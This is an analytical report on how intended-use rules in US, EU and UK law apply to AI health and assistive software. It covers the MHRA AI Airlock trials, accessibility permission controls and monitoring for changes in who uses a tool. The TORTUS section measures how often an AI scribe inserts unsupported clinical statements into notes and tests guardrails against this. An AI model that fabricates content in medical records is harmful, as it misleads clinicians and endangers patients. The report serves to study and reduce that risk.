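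Under its 2022 guidance, the FDA treated software that gives a single recommendation as a device. Under the 2026 version, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. An assistant could therefore tell a doctor the right dose of apixaban for a particular patient, as long as it showed the age, weight and kidney test behind the answer.

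This exclusion in American law applies only to software for health professionals. If the company offered the same assistant to patients, the assistant would lose the exclusion and could count as a medical device, even if the company had not changed the software.

### Why a change plan cannot widen intended use

A predetermined change control plan lists changes a manufacturer may make to a medical device without a new application. The manufacturer describes each change, how it will test the result and the scores the device must reach, and the FDA approves the plan along with the device. For example, the cough company could plan to retrain its program on more recordings or support new microphones, as long as sensitivity and specificity stayed above 90%.

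The company could not use the plan to start selling the program to employers. Most devices reach the American market because the FDA finds them "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, and equivalence requires the same intended use. A plan that changed the intended use would undermine the finding that let the device onto the market. In addition, the plan's tests use clinic patients, so they would not show how well the program works on an employer's staff.

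Few AI devices on the American market have such a plan. For most of the others, the maker must decide with each update whether the change is significant enough to need a new application.

### Intended purpose in EU law

The AI Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider (the company that develops it or sells it under its own name) intends, including the context and conditions of use. The provider's instructions, sales material, statements and technical documents specify this purpose. Even if the stated purpose is narrow, providers of high-risk systems must assess the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as well as those of proper use. Such misuse is use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems.

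Article 25 of the EU AI Act covers cases where someone other than the original provider changes an AI system's purpose. Suppose a company sells an app that captions meetings for deaf employees, and an employer starts using the transcripts to score everyone's performance. The Act treats evaluating workers as a high-risk use, but not captioning. By changing the purpose, the employer can become the provider of a high-risk system, with the provider's duties to manage risks, keep technical documents and monitor the system in use. The captioning company would have to cooperate with the employer and share information, unless it had clearly specified that its app was not to be turned into a high-risk system.

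This rule places the duties on whoever made the change, which is fairer to the captioning company than holding it responsible for every customer. But the employer may not know it has become a provider, and it lacks the test results a provider would normally have. The rule also does little about attackers, who will not file technical documents.

Article 25 does not yet bind the employer in this example. Amendments in 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as evaluating workers, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The Act's bans, including the one on emotion recognition at work, and its duties on makers of general-purpose models already apply.

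A similar rule already applies to medical devices. Under Article 16 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, any importer, distributor or other person who changes the intended purpose of a device on the market takes on the manufacturer's obligations. The postponement therefore matters most for assistive and general-purpose software that is not a medical device.

### The AI Airlock

In the UK, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices under rules from 2002, which assume that a product's function stays the same until its maker redesigns it. A maker can register a Class I device on its own declaration, but a device in Class IIa or above usually needs an assessment by an independent Approved Body.

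The MHRA set up the AI Airlock, a regulatory sandbox where companies and the regulator try out difficult cases together, to test how these rules work for AI. The second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026 and took seven products from 51 applications, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026). Two of the products tested the limits of intended purpose: TORTUS, an AI scribe, and Nu, a health coach from the online healthcare company Numan. The companies wrote their own accounts for the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026), and these accounts are not MHRA policy.

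### Where TORTUS's notes go beyond note-taking

TORTUS drafts notes and referral letters, which the clinician must review. Its maker, TORTUS AI, had registered it in Class I. Its stated purpose is to produce documents for licensed professionals, not to replace their decisions on diagnosis, prescriptions, monitoring or treatment. The company wanted to know how often the notes went beyond that purpose.

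It measured this in four steps.

1. Software splits the note into short pieces and compares each with the transcript and anything the clinician typed into a "context box".
2. It sets aside the pieces that neither source supports.
3. A language model, GPT-5.2, answers three questions about each unsupported piece. Would it lead to a new or changed diagnosis? Would it lead to a change in medication? Could it plausibly affect a clinical decision in some other way?
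4. If any answer is yes for any piece, the whole note counts as having drifted.

The company also tested two protections. The "Shell" checks a draft for unsupported statements and removes or rewrites them. The "Context Guardrail" screens what clinicians type into the context box, to block requests such as one for the most likely diagnosis and a treatment plan. The testers added a prompt to every simulated consultation, and some of these prompts were open requests for things outside TORTUS's purpose. The 580 real consultations came from clinicians' ordinary use. TORTUS AI ran them through a parallel copy of the system that did not affect the patient's note or store any data.

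| Protections switched on | Notes with drift, simulated consultations | Notes with drift, real consultations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 39% |
| Context Guardrail only | 42% | 30% |
| Shell only | 13% | 17% |
| Both | 10% | 20% |

The Shell clearly helped in both simulations and real use. The guardrail helped in the simulations, but the company's statistical analysis found no significant effect in real use. Clinicians typed something into the context box in only 15% of real consultations, and they rarely tried to use the software beyond its purpose.

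With both protections on, a doctor who saw 30 patients in a day would still get about six notes (20%) containing a statement that nobody had made and that might affect care. Sources supported 98.9% of the pieces, and only a little over 1% of the pieces in an average note counted as drift. The 20% figure is higher because a single bad piece counts against a whole note, however long. It is also more useful to a doctor deciding how carefully to read, since one invented sentence about a drug can do harm.

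Few of these statements amounted to a diagnosis. In the simulations with both protections on, 0.3% of notes had drift that concerned a diagnosis, 1% a prescription and 12% something else. (The last figure is inconsistent with the 10% total in the table.) One example was advice to seek help if symptoms got worse, which the clinician had never given. Another was a statement that a patient had no known exposure to asbestos at work, which could make the next doctor less likely to consider the right lung disease.

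TORTUS AI goes too far in concluding that such drift moves a scribe into "Class IIa functional territory". A typist who mishears a dose may cause a wrong prescription, but she has not started prescribing. The introduction to the case studies makes a better distinction. It treats invented or missing content as a safety risk to control, and treats outputs that the maker designs to prioritise information or support decisions as a possible change of purpose. By that standard, the test mostly measured dangerous errors. It would have missed some real changes of purpose, such as a new feature that ranked a patient's problems by urgency, if every item came from the transcript. The company also excluded omissions from the study, so a note that dropped an allergy could pass.

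The company tested its own product and used a language model to make the judgements. The MHRA concluded from another Airlock candidate, an NHS England tool that summarises hospital stays, that a model's judgement is not sufficient assurance by itself. The numbers are better evidence that the Shell works than of exactly how many notes could affect a patient's care.

### The July 2026 guidance on scribes

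On 29 July 2026 the MHRA published guidance that answered part of TORTUS AI's question. Under the guidance, as quoted in HTN's *MHRA clarifies regulatory medical devices status of ambient voice technologies* (2026), scribes are not medical devices if their makers intend them solely for transcribing, summarising, drafting letters or suggesting clinical codes for a clinician to review. According to Health Business' *MHRA publishes guidance on ambient voice technology*, a scribe is a medical device if its maker intends it to support diagnosis or treatment, or if it takes automated action, such as placing orders, without a clinician's review. The MHRA's chief executive, Lawrence Tallon, said the aim was to remove ambiguity and speed up the use of lower-risk tools.

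The line is easy to apply, since a hospital can see whether a scribe orders blood tests. But UK law requires post-market monitoring only for medical devices, so the makers of the simplest scribes now have no duty under device law to look for invented statements like those TORTUS AI found in its notes. Earlier NHS guidance required suppliers to hold a Class I registration to join the NHS list of scribes. The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* objects to the departure from that policy. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports that doctors and patient advocates were dismayed at having to judge the accuracy of products that nobody had trained them to assess.

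Class I registration was weak protection because no outside body checked the maker's declaration. But it gave the maker legal duties, including monitoring.

Yesil (2026) reports in *AI Scribes Facing Strict Medical Device Rules* that Australia's regulator examined 12 scribes and found that eight had functions that met the definition of a medical device. None of the suppliers had registered their product as a device, and they relied on disclaimers instead. If British scribes are similar, many may count as medical devices under the MHRA's criteria without their customers knowing. In *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products*, NHS England tells NHS organisations to check what their chosen product can do and whether it has the right certification.

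### When a wellness coach explains a blood test

Nu is a chatbot in Numan's app for people in its weight-loss programme, some of whom take anti-obesity drugs. It gives advice on food, exercise and habits. Numan regards it as a wellbeing product, not a medical device. The company was considering letting it explain users' blood tests, and wanted to know which addition would change its legal status.

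For this trial, Numan wrote descriptions of four versions of Nu, each able to do more than the one before, and discussed them with regulators, clinicians, industry and a patient representative. It did not run Nu on patients, but it built a prototype of the fourth version with invented patient data. Technical problems prevented a live demonstration.

| Stage | What Nu would draw on | Participants' view |
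|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing personal, only general lifestyle advice | Easy to defend as wellbeing |
| 2 | Diet, sleep, activity and weight | Still easier to defend than the later stages |
| 3 | Blood tests that a clinician has reviewed | Much closer to a medical purpose |
| 4 | Blood tests plus a memory of the user's history | Closer still, since it may amount to monitoring |

Participants compared telling someone that her iron is low, which restates a result, with telling her that she has iron deficiency, which names a condition. But "your iron is low" becomes more medical if the coach, Nu, then recommends supplements or tracks her iron from month to month. Some diseases also change what is normal for a patient, so if Nu has no record that she has one, it might be wrong in a way that neither wording would reveal. The patient representative argued strongly for giving Nu more context, which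 would make its answers more useful.

The discussion did not produce a single threshold, but it showed why a company can cross one without noticing. Blood tests, memory and personal advice might each have looked like a modest addition when Numan reviewed them separately, but together they come close to a service for managing a disease. The MHRA therefore recommends that makers periodically review all of a product's features together.

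Numan also tried describing Nu by its parts, such as the kind of data it used, the importance of its information and its target user. Participants found this more useful than debating verbs in a purpose statement, and thought examples of Nu's actual answers would help more than careful wording. Numan also asked whether Aegis, software that checks Nu's messages afterwards, would need regulating if it checked them before users saw them, but participants ran out of time to discuss this.

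### Disclaimers and actual function

The Numan and TORTUS discussions took place at a workshop on 5 February 2026. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* records the delegates' view that a disclaimer such as "Not a substitute for a doctor's advice" is not enough, and that what a product actually does and the risks it poses should determine whether it is a medical device.

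Under current UK law, by contrast, a product's medical purpose depends on what its maker states in labelling, instructions and promotional material, so a company can influence the product's status by choosing its words. The delegates treated disclaimers and particular verbs as useful signals when they discussed wording in the abstract, but they relied much more on what the product did and who used it when they looked at concrete products. For example, advice to walk 10,000 steps a day seemed like lifestyle advice in general but possibly medical advice for someone taking an obesity drug.

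Even so, the delegates relied partly on wording. They thought "You have this disease" was medical advice but "You may have this disease" was not. A company could pass that test by adding "may" to every answer, and a frightened user might not notice the word. The distinction also fits poorly with the MHRA's existing guidance, under which an indicative diagnosis may count as a direct one if the user is a member of the public.

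Defining intended use by what a product does has a drawback too, because a general chatbot will explain a blood test to anyone who asks. If function were the only criterion, ChatGPT might be a medical device in the UK, along with nearly every other large language model on sale. American law falls between relying on function and relying on the maker's claims, since it treats design and conduct as evidence of what the maker intended, though the FDA's new wellness guidance partly returns to relying on claims.

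Delegates also proposed that companies whose products come close to being medical devices publish a "Disqualification Statement", explaining why the product is not a device and how they keep its functions from expanding into medical use. The MHRA would not enforce these statements, since it has no authority over products that are not devices, but a hospital or journalist could still compare them with the product.

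### Strict limits and general chatbots

Delegates wanted makers to build limits into their products instead of relying on warnings. A wellness tool might be designed not to give diagnoses, or to answer only certain kinds of question. The delegates saw that such limits could backfire. If Nu will not discuss a woman's iron level, she can photograph the result and ask a general chatbot, which may have no such limit. Nobody has assessed that chatbot for this purpose, and it has no information about her treatment.

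General chatbots are a popular alternative to regulated tools for health questions. DHInsights cites company figures of 230 million people a week asking ChatGPT about health and 50 million consumer health questions a day for Microsoft's Copilot. These figures do not show how many people turned to a chatbot because a regulated tool had refused them, and the workshop had no evidence on that. Many have probably never used a regulated tool.

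The delegates said that unregulated language models should stop giving medical advice. That would remove the incentive to switch, but current law does not let the MHRA impose it on products that are not medical devices, and it would take information away from people who have nowhere else to ask. Numan might do better to have the blood-test feature assessed as a medical device, so that Nu could answer the question with evidence behind it. An assessment is slower and more expensive than a disclaimer, so a small company may drop the feature instead.

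Reform could lower the cost. In September 2026 a commission set up by the MHRA recommended a clearer definition of a medical device, changes to the self-declared Class I, and fines for makers that break the law. It also proposed staged authorisation, in which a company first supplies its product to healthcare providers able to supervise it and gathers evidence there for full approval (proposals summarised in HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*). The government accepted all 44 recommendations in October (MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations*, 2026), but this does not yet change the law.

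### Planned changes in the UK

The UK is also preparing to allow predetermined change control plans. Draft regulations from 2026 would permit them only for devices that an Approved Body oversees, which excludes low-risk (Class I) devices. Makers of Class I devices do not need approval for each update, but they have no outside body to ask whether an update has changed the product's purpose.

The Airlock's other candidates show what a plan might contain. NHS England's summarising tool had a plan covering changes to its prompts, reference data, underlying model and monitoring. The plan set out a trigger and the evidence required for each kind of change, and a change could not go ahead if the tool missed the agreed scores. A plan explored for Eye2Gene, which helps to identify inherited eye diseases, would allow newly studied genes to be added as long as the tool's broader purpose stayed the same.

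The maker of DeepX AI, which sorts skin lesions that may be cancer, considered gradually reducing how often a clinician confirms the software's results. This would give the software more power to affect patients without changing the model. The MHRA concludes that the technical size of a change does not determine its importance, and that reducing human confirmation may alter a device's risk and even its class.

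### An illustrative specification

The specification below is for PlainPost, an invented app for people with aphasia, a difficulty with language that often follows a stroke. The app restates letters and web pages in short sentences, reads them aloud and drafts replies. The specification is not a legal template. Some of the rules in the last column would not bind PlainPost directly but are useful models.

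| Part | PlainPost's specification | Rule or finding it draws on |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Adults with aphasia, on their own phones. A helper may set up the app. | AI Act: intended purpose includes the context and conditions of use |
| Purpose | To restate text and draft replies. Advertisements and sales staff may not promise that speech will improve. | 21 CFR 801.4: claims and conduct reveal intent |
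| Excluded use | Explaining what a test result means for the user's health | Numan workshop: personal interpretation of clinical data comes close to a medical purpose |
| Excluded use | Scoring a person's language for an employer | AI Act, Article 25: an employer who changes the purpose can become the provider of a high-risk system |
| Foreseeable misuse | A relative replies in the user's name. The app reads each draft aloud and asks the user to approve it. | AI Act: makers of high-risk systems must assess foreseeable misuse |
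| Powers | It may read pages the user opens and fill in forms. It may not send, sign or pay without the user's approval. | MHRA scribe guidance: automated action without review can bring a product under device rules |
| Changes allowed without a full review | New voices, corrections, or a new model that passes the same tests with people who have aphasia | US and draft UK change plans: agree the changes and tests in advance |
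| Review event | Any new feature, which the maker reviews together with the existing ones | MHRA's recommendation on periodic reviews |
| Review event | Removing the approval step, even for routine replies | DeepX AI: less human confirmation can change the risk |
| Review event | Learning that a clinic uses the app to track recovery | 21 CFR 801.4: knowledge of another use can be part of the evidence of intent |
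| Review event | A large rise in users without aphasia | AI Act: the users are part of the context of use |

The maker should ask regulators about PlainPost's status before launch, because an assistive app may qualify as a medical device even if it never mentions diagnosis. The EU and UK definitions cover some products that compensate for an injury or disability. The maker also needs to monitor who uses the app and why, because the last two review events depend on that information.

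Suppose a rehabilitation clinic asks for 50 copies of PlainPost so that its therapists can see whether patients need fewer simplifications each month. The app would have new users and a new purpose, and its figures might affect treatment. PlainPost's maker would have to either refuse the order or develop a separate version, test whether the number of simplifications reflects recovery, and seek any approval that version needs. Without the specification, a salesperson might have treated the order as an ordinary sale.

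The exclusion on interpreting test results is the hardest to defend to a user. If a letter gives her iron level and the laboratory's normal range, PlainPost may restate both in simpler words. It may also repeat any advice from the doctor in the letter. If she asks what the result means for her, it must tell her to contact the surgery, but aphasia may make a telephone call difficult. The maker could reduce this difficulty by having the app draft a message asking the surgery her question, which stays within the stated purpose and leaves the answer to someone who can see her records.

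## Permissions and exemptions when users change

PlainPost's specification limits what the app may do, but its maker also needs permission from the company that controls the phone's operating system. Suppose the maker wants PlainPost to fill in forms inside any other app. This would help someone with aphasia renew a bus pass, but it would also help a thief empty a bank account. The operating system company has to decide who gets this function, and the people who ask for it may change after launch.

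### Five ways to control access

The company could accept the developer's declaration that the app is for disabled people, ask each user for proof of a disability, or let users switch the function on for a device or a session. It could also give everyone a narrower function, or allow the broad function but ask users to confirm each sensitive action.

| Control | What the company checks | When it checks again | Who can cheat | Who is wrongly shut out |
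|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's declaration | The app's stated purpose | When the developer reports a change, or someone complains | A developer who lies about the purpose | Disabled people who rely on a general-purpose app |
| User's proof | A document or signed statement | At renewal, if there is one | People with forged or borrowed papers | People without a diagnosis, or without the time or money to prove it |
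| Switch | That someone holding the device chose the function | At each session, or never | A scammer who talks the user through the settings | People who cannot find or work the switch |
| Narrower function | That each request stays within fixed limits | At every request | Few people, since there is little to gain | People whose task needs more |
| Confirmation | That the user approves this particular action | At every sensitive action | Software that disguises what it is about to do | People who find each extra press slow or painful |

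Google Play relies on developers' declarations to decide which apps may act autonomously through Android's accessibility service. These declarations take little effort because one form covers all of an app's users. But the developer describes the app's purpose when filing the form, so Google learns little from it about who installs the app later.

A switch requires no paperwork and leaves the choice to the person who knows whether the function is useful. For someone who cannot press a button, the keyword that unlocks an inner-speech decoder serves as a switch. In contrast, users turn on Android's Advanced Protection to take accessibility permission away from most apps.

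Asking users to confirm actions gives the closest control, and it still works if both the users and their goals have changed. The burden falls mainly on disabled people. An extra tap takes most people a second, but someone who selects items by pressing a single switch as a highlight moves across the screen may need half a minute. People who see the same question all day also tend to approve it without reading it.

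### What a check gets wrong

Suppose 100,000 people apply for the form-filling function, and 20,000 of them are disabled. The company checks their documents, admitting 95% of the disabled applicants and blocking 90% of the others.

| Of 100,000 applicants | Disabled | Not disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted | 19,000 | 8,000 |
| Refused | 1,000 | 72,000 |

The check shuts out 1,000 disabled people, and 30% of the people it admits (8,000 of 27,000) are still not disabled.

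As with the cough test, the result depends on who applies. If the function becomes popular and a million people apply, of whom still only 20,000 are disabled, the same check admits 19,000 disabled people and 98,000 others. The check makes errors at the same rate as before, but 84% of the people with access are not disabled.

A stricter check can also exclude more disabled people. If it blocked 99% of the non-disabled applicants but admitted only 80% of the disabled ones, it would let in 800 non-disabled people from the original group instead of 8,000, but turn away 4,000 disabled people instead of 1,000. That is not worthwhile if most of the extra people kept out only wanted to fill in forms faster. Thieves are the most important people to keep out, and they are also the most willing to forge a document.

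These figures exclude people who never apply. If another 5,000 disabled people gave up when they saw the form, the company could still report that it admits 95% of disabled applicants. But it would be serving only 19,000 of the 25,000 who wanted the function, or 76%.

### Proof of disability and captioned telephones

American regulators have tried several of these controls on captioned telephones, which show the other person's words as text. When the dispute began, an assistant listened to each call and repeated the other person's words into speech-recognition software, which produced the captions. Customers paid nothing for the captions because a fund financed by telecommunications companies paid the provider about $1.79 a minute.

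Use of captioned telephones rose so steeply in 2012 that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which runs the fund that pays for the captions, feared the fund would run out of money. One provider, Sorenson, was giving away phones with the captions already turned on. In *Misuse of Internet Protocol (IP) Captioned Telephone Service* (2013), the commission argued that captions could attract people who heard well enough without them but wanted a transcript or were calling from a noisy place. Hearing people use television captions for similar reasons, but the fund paid for every extra minute of phone captions.

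In January 2013 the FCC began requiring a professional's certificate from people who got a phone free or for less than $75. By August it had concluded that certificates were a weak check for new users. It could not supervise hundreds or thousands of hearing professionals, and some providers held events that offered both a free hearing test and a free phone. It therefore dropped the certificate option and set a minimum price of $75, reasoning that people would not pay that much for a phone they did not need. New users still had to sign a statement of need under penalty of perjury.

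The FCC also required captions to be off at the start of each call. People whose disability made it hard to press the button that turned them on could get an exemption, but only with a sworn statement of their own and another from an independent doctor.

In June 2014, a federal appeals court struck down the $75 minimum price and the rule that captions be off by default. In *Sorenson Communications Inc. and CaptionCall, LLC v. Federal Communications Commission*, Judge Brown (2014) found no evidence of fraud and no evidence that the price would deter it. States that already required captions to be off by default had slightly higher average use than other states.

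The FCC had cited survey answers from captioned-phone users who shared their phones with hearing people. Half said the hearing people never turned the captions off, and another quarter said they did so only sometimes. But Brown pointed out that only 164 of the 2,014 people surveyed shared their phones this way, so the sharing that worried the FCC involved about 6% of respondents. The ruling does not establish that misuse was rare, since the FCC admitted it could not measure misuse.

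The FCC considered compulsory assessments again in 2018. The Hearing Loss Association of America and ten other disability and research bodies opposed them in *Misuse of Internet Protocol (IP) Captioned Telephone Service* (2018), preferring to let users certify their own need. Many users are old and some have trouble getting around, so the groups expected that an extra trip to a professional would have a "profound chilling effect" on legitimate use. They attributed the growth in captioned calls to an ageing population that was learning about the service. These groups exist to widen access, but they were right that the FCC had offered little evidence of misuse.

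Requiring proof also reduces users' privacy. Under the 2013 rules, providers had to keep registration records for at least five years after a customer left. In 2019 the FCC ordered them to send users' registration details to a central database, and in January 2026 it proposed registering and verifying users of older, analog relay services too (FCC, 2026). A similar register for PlainPost would list people who have difficulty with language, which would be useful to scammers.

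Some people need assistive tools but have no document to prove it. The FCC declined to set a minimum hearing loss in decibels because that number leaves out other things that make speech hard to follow on a telephone. Someone waiting for a diagnosis may already need help. A woman with a broken wrist may need to control her phone by voice for six weeks, and her certificate could arrive after the cast comes off.

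Checking a person's status makes more sense when the status is related to the risk. A medical licence, for example, is some evidence that its holder can judge an answer about a drug. Proof of disability is mainly useful for rationing something scarce or expensive, because having a disability is no evidence that someone will use a powerful function safely.

Captions may become less expensive. The FCC (2018) allowed providers to produce them with software alone, and users who sign the *Self-Certification* form from ClearCaptions, one such provider, acknowledge that their captions may be produced this way. They still declare under penalty of perjury that they need captions. If software reduces the cost per minute to almost nothing, there will be much less reason to exclude hearing people.

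### Reddit's exemption for accessibility apps

In 2023 the discussion site Reddit exempted some accessibility apps from new charges for using its data. The apps were ordinary programs for reading and posting, not AI, but Reddit introduced the charges partly because companies had been training language models on its comments for free.

From 1 July 2023, apps could make 100 requests a minute to Reddit for free if they identified themselves properly, and had to pay $0.24 for every 1,000 requests beyond that. *Reddit Rehab* (Waltenberger, Voggenreiter and colleagues, 2025) reports that Apollo, a popular iPhone app, had about 900,000 daily users. If each of them made 100 requests a day, Apollo would have owed nearly $8 million a year. Apollo shut down, as did several other apps.

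*Blind people may be unable to use Reddit from July*, a post on AppleVis, a forum for blind people, said that most blind users relied on other developers' apps because Reddit's own iPhone app and websites worked badly with screen readers. Reddit agreed to exempt selected accessibility apps that made no money. Gizmodo (2023) reported that Reddit had signed agreements with Luna, Dystopia and RedReader by 15 June.

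Anyone could install these apps, and some people without disabilities wanted them as replacements. One reviewer on the App Store page for Carbon Fiber Dev's *Dystopia for Reddit* hopes the app will become even a tenth as good as Apollo. Another, who is totally blind, is delighted "to finally be a part of reddit" and hopes the app will survive. Khalid's *The Best Reddit Apps Still Working After API Changes* recommends RedReader and Dystopia to general readers.

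The available figures do not show how many general users moved. Waltenberger and colleagues followed 9,125 people who had posted in the forums of six affected apps. The average number active on Reddit each day fell from 3,263 to 2,548, and the researchers concluded that 22% had left for good. The rest could have switched to Reddit's own app, its website or an exempt app. Reddit's data do not show which app a person uses.

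It seems unlikely that many users moved to RedReader. AppGoblin estimates that RedReader had about 10,400 monthly users in 2026. Even if all of them had been general users looking for a replacement, they would equal only about 1% of Apollo's former daily audience. This compares only scale, since Apollo ran on iPhones and RedReader runs on Android. Some people who tried RedReader in 2023 may also have left by 2026.

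Reddit's ban on making money may have helped limit the number of users, because a developer who cannot charge users or show advertisements has little reason to recruit more. But it also ruled out commercial apps that blind people already used. AppleVis names Apollo and BaconReader among them, and neither was on Reddit's list. Blind people who had learned to use Apollo therefore lost it, despite the exemption Reddit had made for them.

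### A narrower function for everyone

Reddit gave every app a small free allowance and a few apps much more. Phone companies can do something similar with permissions. Under a Google policy set to take effect on 28 October 2026, apps built for Android 17 must use a contact picker if that is enough for their purpose, so they receive only the contacts the user selects. An app that needs the user's precise location for a single action must use a button that provides it for that action only. AppFunctions likewise lets agents perform particular actions without seeing the screen.

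The main argument for this approach is that nobody has to prove they are eligible. The 1,000 disabled people whom the document check refused would get the narrower function along with everyone else, without disclosing a diagnosis. A thief who got it would gain little. The limits also still apply when the users change, just as Utah's drug list applies to every patient who asks for a renewal.

Permission rules are difficult to write because somebody has to predict what users will need. For example, a man who cannot use his hands may want to say "call Maria". His dialling app has to search all his contacts to find her, because he cannot use a picker that requires touch. In such cases, Google lets developers request access to the whole address book if they explain why the picker is not enough.

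A disabled person still needs a broad function to use the whole device. A screen reader limited to approved buttons could not read an unexpected error message. A person who controls a phone with a switch must be able to reach every app, including those whose developers have built nothing for agents. The narrower function may also be inaccessible if the picker or its confirmation button does not work with the person's equipment.

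Such a function can still be limited in other ways. A screen reader needs access to everything on the screen, but it can speak the text without sending it anywhere. The phone could let it read every app while blocking its internet connection. This would protect a blind person's bank details even if the developer later sold the app to a dishonest company. A tool that sends pictures to a remote AI model for description needs a connection, but it could get the user's approval before sending each picture.

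I think the best arrangement for most products is a narrow function available to everyone, plus a broad one for apps that need it.

The company would then have to examine a few hundred apps instead of millions of users, and could focus on what each app does with the access.

### Expiry and re-approval

A permission can outlast the purpose it was granted for. Google addresses this most directly in its rules on text messages and call records. In general, an app may read them only while it is the phone's default app for messages, calls or assistance, and it must stop immediately when the user chooses another. No one has to remember an expiry date, because the permission depends on the app's current role. Google also requires developers to get fresh consent before they use sensitive data for a new purpose.

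An assistive permission could work in a similar way. For PlainPost, the phone company would record the users, purpose and powers it had approved, and any change to these would start a review:

1. The maker reports the change, such as a new version that lets clinics track patients' recovery.
2. People with aphasia keep the functions they already have, but the clinic version gets no access to other apps yet.
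3. The phone company tests whether the new version needs that access, or whether a narrower function would do.
4. It then approves the version, limits its powers or refuses it. If it withdraws an existing permission, it gives users time to find a replacement, unless the app is doing them immediate harm.

PlainPost's specification already makes a large rise in users without aphasia a review event, but such a rise should not end the permission automatically. The people the app was made for would lose it because others had started using it, even though it was still just as useful to them. The reviewer should ask whether the new users bring new risks, and whether the maker has started to design the app for these new users instead.

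Reviews that depend on developers reporting changes will miss those that go unreported, so a fixed expiry date is also useful. The developer should be responsible for renewal, not each user. If all 19,000 disabled people in the earlier example had to spend two hours every year proving their disability again, and 1% no longer qualified, the checks would take 200 hours of users' time for every person removed. HLAA and its partners objected to repeated checks because the hearing loss that makes people need captions rarely reverses. A person with a temporary injury could instead choose an end date when switching the function on, and extend it if recovery took longer.

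Existing users also need time to adjust when the rules change. In 2013 the FCC gave providers 180 days to register people who already had captioned phones. It had first proposed 90 days, but extended the period to reduce the risk that eligible people would lose the service. After the deadline it stopped paying providers for anyone still unregistered, which put pressure on providers, but a customer who had overlooked a letter could still lose captions.

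When permission for assistive software expires, the user may lose the means of renewing it. For example, a paralysed man whose control app loses access overnight may be unable to open the settings and restore it. The phone should therefore warn him well in advance, let him renew the permission through the app itself, and keep basic control working during a review.

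## Monitoring for changes in users and goals

PlainPost's specification calls for a review if many people without aphasia start using the app, but its maker has to notice them first. Makers usually monitor how often their software fails. This can miss a change in who uses the app, because the overall failure rate may fall while the app gets much worse for its original users.

### How an average hides the original users

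Suppose PlainPost launches with 10,000 users, half of whom have aphasia. It fails on 4% of their requests and 2% of other users' requests, for example by leaving a deadline out of a simplified letter. A newspaper then recommends it for dull office documents, and 90,000 people without aphasia install it. The maker adjusts the next version using corrections from users, most of whom now prefer a denser style. The failure rate for people with aphasia rises to 12%.

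| If each user makes one request | At launch | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Failures, users with aphasia | 200 of 5,000 (4%) | 600 of 5,000 (12%) |
| Failures, other users | 100 of 5,000 (2%) | 1,900 of 95,000 (2%) |
| All failures | 300 of 10,000 (3%) | 2,500 of 100,000 (2.5%) |

The maker sees the overall failure rate fall from 3% to 2.5%, although failures among the original users, people with aphasia, have tripled. They now make up 5% of users instead of 50%, so their failures barely affect the average. Their failure rate would have to reach 22% before the overall rate returned to 3%.

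The maker could calculate a separate rate for people with aphasia if it knows who they are. If it doesn't, it could group accounts by the date they joined. The 10,000 original accounts now have 700 failures, a rate of 7%, up from 3% at launch. This comparison requires no health information, though it misses people with aphasia who joined later.

### Signs of a new use

The goal an app serves can change while every failure rate stays the same, as when accurate notes from AI scribes helped hospitals bill more. The maker has to look at what people use the app for to notice such a change, and every available sign is ambiguous.

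| Sign | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of task | A new purpose, such as a sudden rise in exam texts | Who is asking, since a patient and a therapist may submit the same letter |
| Time and place of use | A workplace or clinic, if requests cluster at one address in office hours | Whether the people there are staff, patients or visitors |
| Accounts per device | A shared tablet, perhaps one that a clinic passes between patients | Whether the sharing matters, since families and day centres share tablets too |
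| Complaints | Harms that the maker never thought to count | How common they are, especially if users find it hard to write a complaint |
| Marketing and reviews | A purpose that sales staff or customers describe openly | How many people follow the suggestion, or what attackers are doing |

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists further signs for hospitals: clusters of cases in which clinicians overrule the software, requests for technical help, and the time staff take to deal with each output. Delegates at a February 2026 workshop, described in the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop*, suggested that shorter reviews and less feedback could mean clinicians have stopped checking a tool's work carefully. They added that other things affect how long a review takes; an experienced user, for example, may have become faster.

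Complaints are the easiest sign to collect, but people who are happy with an unintended use have no reason to complain. In *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for Google, think complaints and reports of serious incidents are unlikely to be enough for generative AI. They note that people change their prompts and expectations as they get used to a model, so a goal shift can happen gradually among the same users.

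Several signs together are more informative than one. If 30 accounts on one tablet are all active on weekday mornings and all submit the same test passage, a clinic is probably using PlainPost to assess patients. The maker can then ask the clinic whether it is.

### Estimating the share of out-of-scope use

The maker also needs to know how much of the total use falls outside the app's stated purpose. Staff cannot read every request, so they might train a classifier to flag the ones that look out of scope, such as questions about what a blood test means. The classifier will miss some of these and wrongly flag some ordinary requests:

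flagged share = (sensitivity × true share) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Sensitivity and specificity work as they did for the cough test, with out-of-scope requests in place of ill people. Rearranging gives the true share:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the classifier flags 12% of requests, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, the true share of out-of-scope requests is 0.07 ÷ 0.75, or about 9.3%. Of 10,000 requests, about 933 are out of scope, and the classifier flags about 747 of those along with 453 that are in scope. The estimate is useful for the app as a whole, but a flag is a poor basis for suspending someone's account, because more than a third of flagged requests are in scope.

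A small error in the specificity can greatly change the estimated share of out-of-scope use. If staff measured the specificity by checking 400 ordinary requests by hand, the true figure could easily be two percentage points higher or lower, and the share of out-of-scope use could then be anywhere from about 7% to 12%.

### Why hand-checked samples go out of date

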